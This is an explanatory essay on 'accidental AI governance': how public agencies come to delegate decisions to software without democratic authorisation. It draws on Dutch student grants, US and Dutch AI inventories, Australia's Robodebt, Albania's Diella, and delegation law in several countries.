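# Accidental AI governance: public decisions delegated to algorithms without democratic authorisation

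## How public decisions come to be made by algorithms

Public bodies in many countries use software to decide individual cases, such as whether a family receives a benefit, which tax return an inspector opens, or how much a speeding driver pays. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an official makes by adopting the software's output. Agencies usually introduce such software one deployment at a time, often for ordinary reasons such as a backlog or a shrinking staff. "Accidental AI governance" is a not yet settled term for the worry that these deployments can together become a way of governing people that no elected body chose. The worry predates the current generation of AI, and much of the software that prompts it is very simple.

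### From fixed rules to language models

Guidelines from the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security define an algorithm as a mathematical formula or model that a computer executes to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition covers everything from a short list of conditions to a chatbot. No Dutch statute defines an automated administrative decision, according to the legal study *Netherlands* (2026).

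The simplest algorithms used in public decisions apply fixed business rules. A person writes out every condition in advance (if the household's income is below this amount, pay that amount), and anyone who has the rules can retrace the result by hand. The Dutch healthcare inspectorate uses a decision tree of this kind, which it describes in the government's public Algorithm Register. New care providers fill in a form, and the tree helps the inspectorate choose which to look at first.

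To produce a machine-learned score, developers give a program many past cases with known outcomes. The program finds the combination of features that best predicts those outcomes and uses it to give each new case a number, so nobody writes the scoring rule. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites the model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses to assess risk in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age.

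Language models, the technology inside chatbots, learn from large collections of text and produce text in response to instructions. They have spread quickly through the American government. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported a statement by Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House's Office of Management and Budget, that more than three quarters of the large federal agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can look up a record, fill in a form and send a letter without waiting for a person between steps. Clear public examples of agents settling citizens' cases are hard to find. The US Department of Veterans Affairs does list a security product called "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", which suggests software that acts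 on its own findings, though it may not contain a language model.

Mark and Morison prefer the term "algorithmic decision making" to "AI" because it covers any system that takes over all or part of a decision, whatever the technology. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), by contrast, excludes from its definition of AI any system that runs only on human-written rules. A program that refuses benefit claims by a fixed formula can therefore affect many people without counting as AI under the OMB definition.

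### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means passing a decision to another person, body or system while remaining formally responsible for it. Delegation to software can be divided into four degrees: the software informs the official, ranks or filters the cases, proposes a default, or makes the decision itself. The degree does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, since even a ten-line formula can decide a case outright.

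Anna, an invented claimant, applies for housing benefit. She earns €1,200 a month, and the income limit is €1,600. In March her employer also paid her €900 in wages owed from the previous year, so the payroll record for that month shows €2,100.

If the software only informs, it fetches the payroll figure and shows it to an official, who notices that the March figure looks odd, telephones Anna, hears about the back pay and grants the claim. Dutch municipalities get this kind of help from the Intelligence Bureau, which maps and verifies the bank accounts of residents on benefits, according to its entry in the Algorithm Register. Such information can still mislead officials. In February 2026 Dutch justice inspectors criticised the probation service for using faulty algorithms to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*,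 2026).

Suppose instead that the software ranks claims. It compares the €1,200 that Anna declared with the €2,100 on record, scores her claim as suspicious and moves it to the fraud team's queue. Nobody has refused her claim, but she waits for weeks while other people's go through. Filtering works in a similar way and can be harder to see. Another Algorithm Register entry describes how a Dutch municipality polices a pedestrian zone by camera. An algorithm checks each number plate and passes on a picture only if the vehicle seems to have no right of access, so no officer looks at the rest. OMB's guidance on risk covers such omissions by including cases in which an AI system "silently declines to take an action".

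At the third degree, the official opens Anna's file and finds the outcome already filled in as "refuse, income above limit". The official can override the software with a different decision, but that means spotting the back pay and probably writing a justification, while accepting the refusal takes one click. Some public bodies require a real check. One Dutch redaction tool underlines personal data in documents, and an employee has to look at every page before the software blacks anything out. Such checks need staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture used that word about keeping a human in the loop after cuts. Researchers have separately tested how well officials catch errors even when they have the time.

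When the software decides, it also sends Anna the refusal, and an official reads her file only if she objects. The mistaken figure is the same in all four versions. A trained official is well placed to notice it in the first version, but only Anna can notice it in the last, and she may not know which figure the software used.

### From the street to the system

Dutch student grants went through much of this sequence over about thirty years. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) used student grants and traffic fines to trace how computers affect discretion, the freedom to choose that the law leaves to an official.

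The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have real latitude in how they do it. In a 1980 book, he argued that their routines effectively become public policy. Early student grants officers fit the description. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for university too.

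Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Bovens and Zouridis explain what followed by arguing that automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. A printed decision needs a template, a template needs fixed categories, and fixed categories need a standard method of assessment, which determines what facts the agency collects. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, an arrangement called screen-level bureaucracy. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers. Most of the officers' discretion had already gone before Parliament passed the act, which confirmed the change.

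From about 1996 the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. Students entered their own data, and the agency connected its computers to those of the tax authority and the municipalities. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody routinely handles individual cases. The remaining staff design and maintain systems, manage production, or answer questions and objections.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moves at this stage to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code. These people must decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. In one example, the agency built its software on one reading of the rule on students' travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected that reading. A misreading in the code affects every case to which the rule applies, rather than only those handled by an officer who misreads it.

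Bovens and Zouridis see considerable benefits in the change. One is that an expert system's decision is not influenced by whether an official sees the applicant arrive by car. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where such systems supported the whole decision, though officials relied too heavily on systems that covered only part of it. But they fear rigidity. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the system that began in 1990, cameras record the offence, computers issue a fixed fine, and the law no longer permits the reduction. The legislature itself removed the discretion in that case. However, Bovens and Zouridis write that, across the two transformations as a whole, politicians approved the changes in regulations and the spending on computers without ever explicitly debating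 whether the result was desirable.

The account rests on two Dutch cases and covers only "decision-making factories", large, centralised agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar files. It leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument to organisations that use data science to plan their interventions. A wider literature review, *Digital discretion*, concludes that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking, and suggests that this can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

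### How a legislature keeps control

Legislatures ordinarily control administration in several ways. They pass statutes that fix who is entitled to what, and where they cannot foresee the details, they delegate the power to make rules, usually within limits. They vote the budget, so they can refuse to fund a system. They oversee agencies through questions, hearings and auditors. Courts then decide whether a particular action stayed within the law. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the continental European tradition requires that the action have a basis in law, that the law supply a standard for its content, and that the administration apply the law. Legislatures have begun to use these controls on software. The Dutch government reported that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, after members of parliament tabled several motions about gaps in the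 register. In *Government Departments*, Murray (2026) answered for the British government a parliamentary question of January 2026 about how many AI tools were in live use and what human oversight applied. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that an inspector general told the US Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better, after Congress and its audit office had already criticised the agency over AI.

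### How much of it there is

Federal law requires US agencies to list their uses of AI, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes the combined inventory. The 2025 inventory, last updated on April 14, 2026, contains 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies rated as high-impact (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that using AI to decide benefit claims or detect benefit fraud is high-impact.

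The number of AI uses listed by federal agencies has risen 69% from the revised 2024 total of 2,133, which FedScoop reported. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also puts the rise at 69%. Government Executive gave a figure of 105% because it started from an earlier 2024 total of 1,757. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mostly because it began to report research projects. Among uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, Brookings found that nearly 60% were being piloted or had not yet been deployed. About 9% of the whole list consists of systems that agencies have retired.

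Other features of the count lower it. It leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and all software that runs on fixed rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify that they use certain off-the-shelf products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact.

The high-impact label therefore matters a great deal, and it also triggers duties such as testing before deployment and human review for the people affected. Agencies decided that 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories were not high-impact, many of them on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought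 it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Their objection is strongest for software that informs or ranks, because an agency can always say that an official makes the decision afterwards. The category may yet shrink, since the federal personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

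The Dutch Algorithm Register covers municipalities as well as ministries, and includes algorithms that follow fixed rules. On June 5, 2026, its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations, up from 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. Only 41 were high-risk AI systems, while 653 were classed as "impactful algorithms", a category that also includes the healthcare inspectorate's decision tree. The register has been far from complete. When the national Court of Audit questioned 70 central government bodies in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register, though not all had to be, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) noted. Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, lists over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early research to full deployment, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first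 register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

These totals count entries, not decisions. A single entry may be a tool that one office uses to summarise documents, or a system that processes every claim for a national benefit.

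## What an accidental AI governance regime is

An accidental AI governance regime is a connected set of automated decisions that governs people although no body answerable to voters chose the whole. A usable definition needs four conditions:

1. Software settles, or strongly shapes, what people receive or must do.
2. The systems are linked or uniform enough that a person cannot avoid them by going to another office.
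3. No body answerable to voters chose the whole.
4. Each step was defensible on its own terms.

The example of Anna, the invented claimant whose back pay distorted her payroll record, shows how these fit together. Suppose that three public bodies in her city bought software in three different years. The housing office's program refuses her claim and records "undeclared income". The childcare office wants to avoid repeating another office's investigation, so its program copies the record and suspends her subsidy. The debt office offers instalments only to people with a clean record, so its program requires Anna to pay an old parking debt at once. Each manager had a sensible reason for the purchase. No council or parliament debated a rule under which a family loses its housing benefit, its childcare subsidy and the right to pay in instalments because of one unusual month's pay. Yet that is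 the operative rule, meaning the rule that decides cases in practice, even if the statute differs.

### What remains when a condition is missing

If the three programs only showed officials the payroll figure, their output would be advice, and the officials would be responsible for deciding how to treat Anna, even if they treated her badly. The boundary between advice and decision is blurred because a ranking or a default can determine the result in most cases even when officials formally make every decision. A reasonable test is whether people in Anna's position would usually get a different result if the software's output were different.

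If the offices neither shared records nor applied the same rules, the city would have scattered tools. American courts look roughly like this now. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe how Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, began using AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. They add that judges may not have to disclose such use. A losing party can often still appeal to judges who work differently. Schneier and Sanders are open to judges choosing their own tools, but they worry about one company's product dominating the judiciary. Appeals would then go from one judge using the product to another.

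If a legislature had debated and passed the combined rule, the result would be enacted automation, like the fixed Dutch speeding fines. Such automation can be harsh, but voters know whom to blame. The word "whole" matters in this condition because elected bodies usually approve some of the parts, such as a budget for computers or a statute on data sharing.

Now suppose that the director of the housing office knew that the program misread back pay and kept it running to save money. That is an ordinary abuse of power, which governments have long had ways of dealing with. Anna may not care, since she loses the same money either way, but the remedy differs. A government can dismiss a director who hid a known fault, but it has nobody to dismiss if every manager acted sensibly. "Defensible" has to refer to what people knew at the time, because almost any failed system looks indefensible afterwards.

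### Accidental, implicit, and rules for AI companies

A set of rules is accidental if nobody intended the whole, and a rule is implicit if it is in force but nobody has stated it. The two often occur together, but not always. If all three offices in Anna's city published their rules in full, the combination would still be accidental. A minister who quietly ordered a program to refuse more claims would create an implicit rule on purpose.

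Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a problem close to the minister's case in *Beyond Individual Accountability*. He argues that governments tend to carry out significant political decisions through technical choices that look innocuous. A risk score, for instance, can mark a whole type of family as dangerous without anyone having to defend that view in public. Publishing the score and its effects would do much to fix this. Publication helps much less when the regime is accidental, because each office can publish its own part while nobody examines how the parts combine.

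Here, "AI governance" means government by means of software, though the phrase usually means rules for the companies that develop AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons separates the two as a "weak" and a "strong" form of democratic control. The weak form covers only the state's own use of AI, which must be transparent, follow validly enacted laws, and be supervised by an authority independent of the executive. The strong form covers all AI, including whether some areas of life should have any.

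A country could regulate its AI developers strictly and still fail the weak test. It could even fail by using fixed-rule software that the American budget office does not count as AI.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of this idea comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1970s and 1980s he described "technological somnambulism", a tendency to sleepwalk through technical changes that remake the conditions of people's lives. He also compared technologies to legislation, because both can set a framework for public life that lasts for generations.

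Bogiatzis-Gibbons applies to AI Winner's distinction between two ways a technology can be political. A technology is incidentally political if its design or arrangement settles a dispute within a community. Welfare software can do this even when it is full of errors, because decisions that are hard to appeal help a government that wants to spend less. A technology is inherently political if it encourages and depends on a particular social order. Large language models, for example, suit a market with a few very large firms because training them takes so much computing power.

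Winner contributes the idea that buying a system can have the same effect as passing a law. His image of sleepwalking is harder to defend, because it suggests that people would have objected if they had noticed what was happening, and that has to be shown case by case. Some Dutch students, for example, may well have preferred a decision by a computer to one by a head of department who judged them by their cars.

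The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word "algocracy" for rule through code. The philosopher John Danaher later used it to ask whether an algorithm's decisions can be legitimate if the people subject to them cannot understand how it reached them. In Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025), Maja Fjaestad and Simon Vinge define algocracy as "bureaucracy concealed inside algorithms, beyond the reach of democratic scrutiny". They describe a Swedish case in which an automated system placed thousands of pupils in the wrong schools. The local government refused to release the code, arguing that the plaintiffs had not proved they needed it, although they could hardly prove this without seeing the code.

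Algocracy in this sense is about what people can see and understand, so a system can be an algocracy even if the government fully intended it. Fjaestad and Vinge apply the word to most if not all algorithmic scandals, including Britain's Post Office case, in which courts wrongly convicted people because of faulty software. The word is therefore useful for labelling a type of harm, but too broad to explain how the harm came about.

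The philosopher Seth Lazar has raised related questions about private companies, whose algorithms shape how people deal with one another online. Governments also often pay companies to carry out public decisions. For example, private insurers use algorithms to approve or deny care under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Schneier and Sanders estimate that this affects about thirty million Americans. Voters cannot remove an insurer, but patients can sometimes change insurers, so the condition that nobody can go elsewhere is only partly met unless most insurers use similar software.

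Schneier and Sanders write that AI has entered democratic government "largely without our notice or consent" and is transforming it incrementally. But one of their examples is hard to call accidental. They report that in December 2025 the federal agency that runs Medicare began a programme that pays vendors for using AI to quickly reject "wasteful" requests for treatment. They describe a deliberate choice to benefit from AI without restricting its possible harms. Their account of judges who consult chatbots without telling anyone is better evidence of change without notice.

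Gretzinger's essay in *The Gradient* gives the plainest statement of the idea that every step is defensible. Gretzinger describes seven steps from AI that searches and summarises to fully autonomous AI government, and argues that institutions take them "one reasonable efficiency gain at a time". Gretzinger asserts that every institution follows much the same sequence but does not trace any one institution through all the steps, so the essay is best read as a hypothesis.

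Heidelberg (2026), in *Nobody's Decision*, challenges the word "accidental". He argues that AI has roots in the theory of organisations as well as in computer science. Some of its earliest thinkers, such as Herbert Simon, worked on both, and in his view they wanted to perfect systems of control that had outgrown human abilities. Governments had tried to keep power in check through transparency, accountability and regulation, and he argues that AI developed partly to complete those systems. Heidelberg calls the result iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. He offers no policy programme because he thinks the urge to find such solutions feeds the problem.

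If Heidelberg is right, a city like Anna's did not arrive at its combined rule by pure chance. Three managers who had never met bought similar tools because their profession had taught them all to want fewer unchecked payments. The result could still be an accident in the narrower sense that nobody chose the particular combination. His further claim, that controlling AI will require AI, seems too strong for much of the software in public offices, since a parliament can abolish a formula without AI.

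### Robodebt: implicit, but not accidental

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight.

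A hypothetical worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Her average over the full year was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treated A$1,000 as concealed income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. The department invited her to prove otherwise and demanded money back if she could not. It made such demands for income years as far back as 2010–11.

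The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme came about. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security legislation. On 20 February 2015 its minister, Scott Morrison, authorised further work on the proposal. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March 2015, in one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, the submission did not mention the averaging or the legal problems with it.

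The scheme began as a pilot later that year. By the end of 2016 critics were calling it inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and the department paused it in January 2017. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, concluded that it complied with the law, and the department resumed it. It stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply. SBS reports that the scheme had taken more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably including people who received demands but did not pay.

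Robodebt clearly determined what people owed, and claimants could not escape it by visiting another office, because one department ran it for the whole country. It is less clear whether an elected body chose it. Ministers approved a budget measure called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", which contained the scheme, but their papers left out its defining calculation, which treated averaged income as actual income. The scheme also went ahead without the change in the law that the Department of Social Services had earlier thought necessary. On balance, nobody answerable to voters knowingly chose this method of calculation.

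It fails the requirement that each step be defensible. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager in the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, another senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. On the balance of probabilities, it found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people it had investigated, including Morrison.

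The condition has to cover everyone whose step the scheme needed, even if most of them acted defensibly. A minister who relied on the submission, a programmer who coded the division and an Ombudsman who relied on what officials provided could all explain themselves. But if their innocence were enough, any sufficiently good deception would turn an abuse of power into an accident. In a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the missing legal basis, which would be too serious to call accidental.

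Robodebt was implicit, at least at first, because the averaging rule that decided people's debts appeared in neither the statute nor the Cabinet submission. Critics had identified the rule by the end of 2016, but the scheme still ran, with a pause, for more than two years.

### Diella: an open appointment with undisclosed rules

Albania's government was very public about its AI "minister", Diella, which started in early 2025 as a text assistant on the state's portal for online services. *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms* (Jasperse, 2025) describes it as an OpenAI chatbot that runs on Microsoft's cloud. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

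The legal documents were more modest. In a decree of 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister and made him responsible "for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister", as The Independent quoted it in English. Diella was not on the list of ministers Begaj approved three days later. When Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a screen on 18 September, opposition members walked out. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella, Channels TV reported.

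Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees, and the court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement. The court stated the broad principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It concluded, however, that it could not review the decrees because they laid down no general rules, the members were not themselves party to a conflict between state bodies, and Diella was not an office-holder whose appointment the court could examine.

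In its full reasons, released on 9 November, the court called Diella an instrument for processing data in public procurement, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

Rama appointed Diella deliberately and openly. But a company bidding for a road contract needs to know which features of a bid count and how heavily, and it can't learn either from the title of "minister". In October 2025 DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. A government can therefore announce that software will have a role in public decisions without stating the rules it will apply.

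Diella also shows why the condition about effects should be checked first. DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions, and one IT specialist told the broadcaster it was "just a chatbot". The court's description of a procurement tool suggests a larger role, but Zëri mentions no tender that Diella decided. On this evidence, Albania does not have an AI governance regime, even though it has given an AI the title of minister.

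That could change without any new decree. The court's principle concerns the legal right to decide, which stays with human officials even if they adopt every ranking the software gives them. Rama set a more demanding standard in a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He said that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and argued that every decision affecting the public needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it.

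Berisha's question about control has some merit. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* cites a report in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* that anti-corruption prosecutors had ordered house arrest for the two most senior officials of the agency that built Diella. The prosecutors suspect that tenders were steered towards friendly companies. Their suspicions concern officials' conduct, not Diella's output, but whoever sets up a procurement tool can influence which bids look good.

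### Is it only administration?

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still think that "regime" is too grand a word for ordinary administration. No legislature has ever chosen every part of a bureaucracy. Ministries have always relied on manuals and forms that no member of parliament has read, and on habits such as the front-line routines that Lipsky described. Most of those routines were defensible. Without the word "software", the sceptic concludes, the four conditions would describe every modern government. Even Schneier and Sanders, who are worried, expect people to be governed *with* AI for some time rather than fully *by* it.

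"Regime" can simply mean a body of rules that work together, as in "tax regime". Used this way, the word does not imply that anyone has seized power.

Software can make rules harder to escape. When officials followed their own habits, a claimant who met a harsh official could hope for a kinder one next time. National manuals had already reduced that variation, so uniformity alone is not new. But people still had to apply the manual, and any of them might notice an absurd result and call someone about it. Robodebt sent demands based on a simple division and left recipients to find the mistake. Linked systems can also let a record in one office suspend a benefit run by another without anyone reading it. When records were on paper, someone had to carry a file from the housing office across town before it could affect a childcare subsidy, and that person had a chance to read it.

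So the sceptic is right wherever the links are missing, which probably includes a large share of the entries in the Dutch and American inventories. A tool that summarises documents in one office is not part of a regime just because many other offices also have tools. To show that a government has an accidental regime, somebody would have to follow real cases from one agency's software into another's, as with Anna's record of "undeclared income", and find that no official along the way could have stopped the error.

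## What counts as democratic authorisation

Democratic authorisation is permission traceable to an elected legislature. It can be express (stated in a statute), implied (read into a general power) or retrospective (given after the fact). Legislatures almost never approve software in detail, and it would be odd to expect them to. In the difficult cases, an agency can point to something the legislature did, but few legislators were thinking of software at the time.

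### What an agency can point to

Suppose Anna learns that a computer refused her housing benefit and asks who allowed a computer to decide. The housing office could give any of six answers, which range from strong evidence of democratic consent to almost none.

The strongest form of democratic authorisation is a statute that names the automated decision. Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code, in force since 2017, lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by automated means unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Members of parliament who voted for it knew that computers would settle people's tax bills. Their votes are weaker evidence that they approved the settings used to select cases for an official, because the Fiscal Code bars publication of those settings where it could endanger fair taxation.

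A statute can also let computers make an official's decisions across a whole area of law. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act allows the department's Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make any decision the Secretary could make under social security law. Parliament accepted computers as decision-makers, but it could not know which programs the department would later write. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt, but it did not make the scheme's income averaging lawful.

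More often, the office has only a general power, such as a duty to "determine claims", and its lawyers read this to include using software. They are often right, since an office can buy calculators without a vote in parliament. A general power shows that the legislature wanted claims determined and trusted the office to choose the method. We can only guess whether the legislature would have accepted a particular program, and the guess becomes less reliable the more the program changes who receives what.

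A budget line shows that the legislature was willing to pay for something. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the US Supreme Court applied a strict test for when funding also counts as authorisation. The case concerned a Japanese American woman whom the government had detained during the war while conceding that she was loyal. The government argued that Congress had approved such detentions by funding the agency that ran the camps. The court replied that an appropriation ratifies a power only if it plainly shows a purpose to grant that precise power. Under this test, a vote to fund "digital modernisation" would not authorise an agency to delegate its decisions to an algorithm.

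Retrospective approval comes after the system is running, as with the Dutch student finance act of 1986, which confirmed a loss of discretion that had mostly happened already. In one respect this is better evidence of authorisation than a budget line, because legislators can examine the actual system before they vote. But by then people have lived under an unauthorised system for years. The agency may also no longer have the staff to work any other way, and approval is weaker evidence when refusal has become impractical.

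The last answer is that the legislature has never objected. Its silence might mean approval, ignorance or deadlock.

This scale ranks systems by consent, which has little to do with how well they treat people. A formula can be cruel even if a parliament expressly authorised it, or generous even if the office running it has no clear authority.

### How much a legislature may hand over

Some constitutions limit a legislature's power to delegate, an idea older than any of them. John Locke wrote in 1689 that the people give a legislature power "to make laws, and not to make legislators".

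Under the US non-delegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its legislative power. Since a 1928 case about import duties, the test has been whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the power. Courts apply the test leniently. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act in two 1935 cases, and no federal statute has failed the test there since. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the court upheld a telecommunications fund whose charges a regulator sets with the help of a private company, partly because the regulator kept the final say. The newer major questions doctrine is stricter, requiring Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a decision of great economic or political significance.

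Both rules concern what Congress gives to an agency, and do not directly cover an agency handing that work to software. A narrower rule is more relevant. In *US Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may usually delegate decisions to their own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. A program leased from a company is neither staff nor quite an outsider, so whether an agency needs Congress's permission to delegate decisions to it may depend on how much of the judgement the company supplies.

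Under the essential-matters rule, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed in the 1970s, parliament must itself decide whatever is essential to the exercise of basic rights. The more deeply a measure intrudes on those rights, the more precise the statute has to be.

The court applied this to software in February 2023. Police in the state of Hesse had used a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir since 2017, and the state parliament authorised such analysis in 2018. The court held that provision unconstitutional, along with a similar one in Hamburg, because neither parliament had sufficiently limited the data that police could analyse or the methods they could use. The court reasoned that a parliament could leave technical details to the police but had to set the main limits itself. Hesse therefore lacked adequate authorisation even though it had a statute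 about automated analysis. An American court would probably have required only some guidance from the legislature and found that the statute provided it.

### When a computer's output counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2)(b) makes an exception to this prohibition for decisions authorised by EU or national law, provided that the law includes suitable safeguards for the person's rights and interests.

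This does not guarantee that parliament will vote. Under the GDPR's introductory recitals, a "legal basis" need not be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one. A minister's regulation can be enough if it is clear and its effects are foreseeable. The authorisation can also be very broad. Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR permits automated decisions wherever they are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, unless they rest on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. That clause could cover many fixed-rule programs that no member of parliament has considered. Finland has legislated more specifically.

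Australian provisions such as section 6A instead treat a decision made by a computer program as a decision of the official who arranged for its use. The Federal Court case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why this matters.

Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014 he received a letter offering a payout figure of about A$839,000, described as including the interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later said he still owed interest. An official had typed some details into a template, and a computer had produced the letter, which the official did not read before it was sent.

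Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to cancel the remaining interest. Two of the three judges disagreed, holding that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but nobody had concluded that the interest should be cancelled, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

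The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought that automation was making the old expectation that every official decision involves human thought outdated, and that an agency should not be able to disown something it has issued as a decision. His worry applies to refusals too. If nobody thought about Anna's claim, the office could argue that the letter refusing it was not a decision, and her right to appeal against "decisions" might then be useless.

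A provision like section 6A prevents that result by treating a computer's decision as the Secretary's. This is a fiction, because the Secretary has never heard of the thousands of cases decided this way. Officials in New South Wales had no such provision when they used software to take money from debtors' bank accounts. The federal government has promised a general framework for automated decisions.

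### Whether existing powers are enough

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American agencies can use machine learning under their existing powers. They think the non-delegation doctrine favours such software, because an agency must train it towards a mathematical objective, such as minimising the number of wrong payments. That is far more precise than "the public interest", a phrase that courts have accepted as an intelligible principle. Courts also distrust delegation to private parties, who may favour themselves, but an algorithm has no business interests. Coglianese and Lehr regard the program as a tool, rather like a measuring instrument, because officials choose its objective and can switch it off. They also conclude that agencies could satisfy the requirements on due process, discrimination and transparency with careful design.

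The argument is partly right, but an objective can be precise without any elected person having approved it. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI system used in civic life as an "embodiment of public policy". The reason, given in its discussion of training, is that whoever builds a model must decide how many errors of one kind to tolerate to avoid errors of another. In a benefit office, that means deciding how many honest claimants like Anna the office will wrongly suspect for each fraud it catches. If the statute doesn't settle this, an engineer or a manager does.

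The point about self-interest is also weaker than it looks. A program may have no interests, but the company that supplies and adjusts it does, especially if the company's pay depends on the results. The argument fits language models less well, because an agency that uses one usually writes instructions in ordinary language, and another organisation has already trained the model towards objectives the agency did not set.

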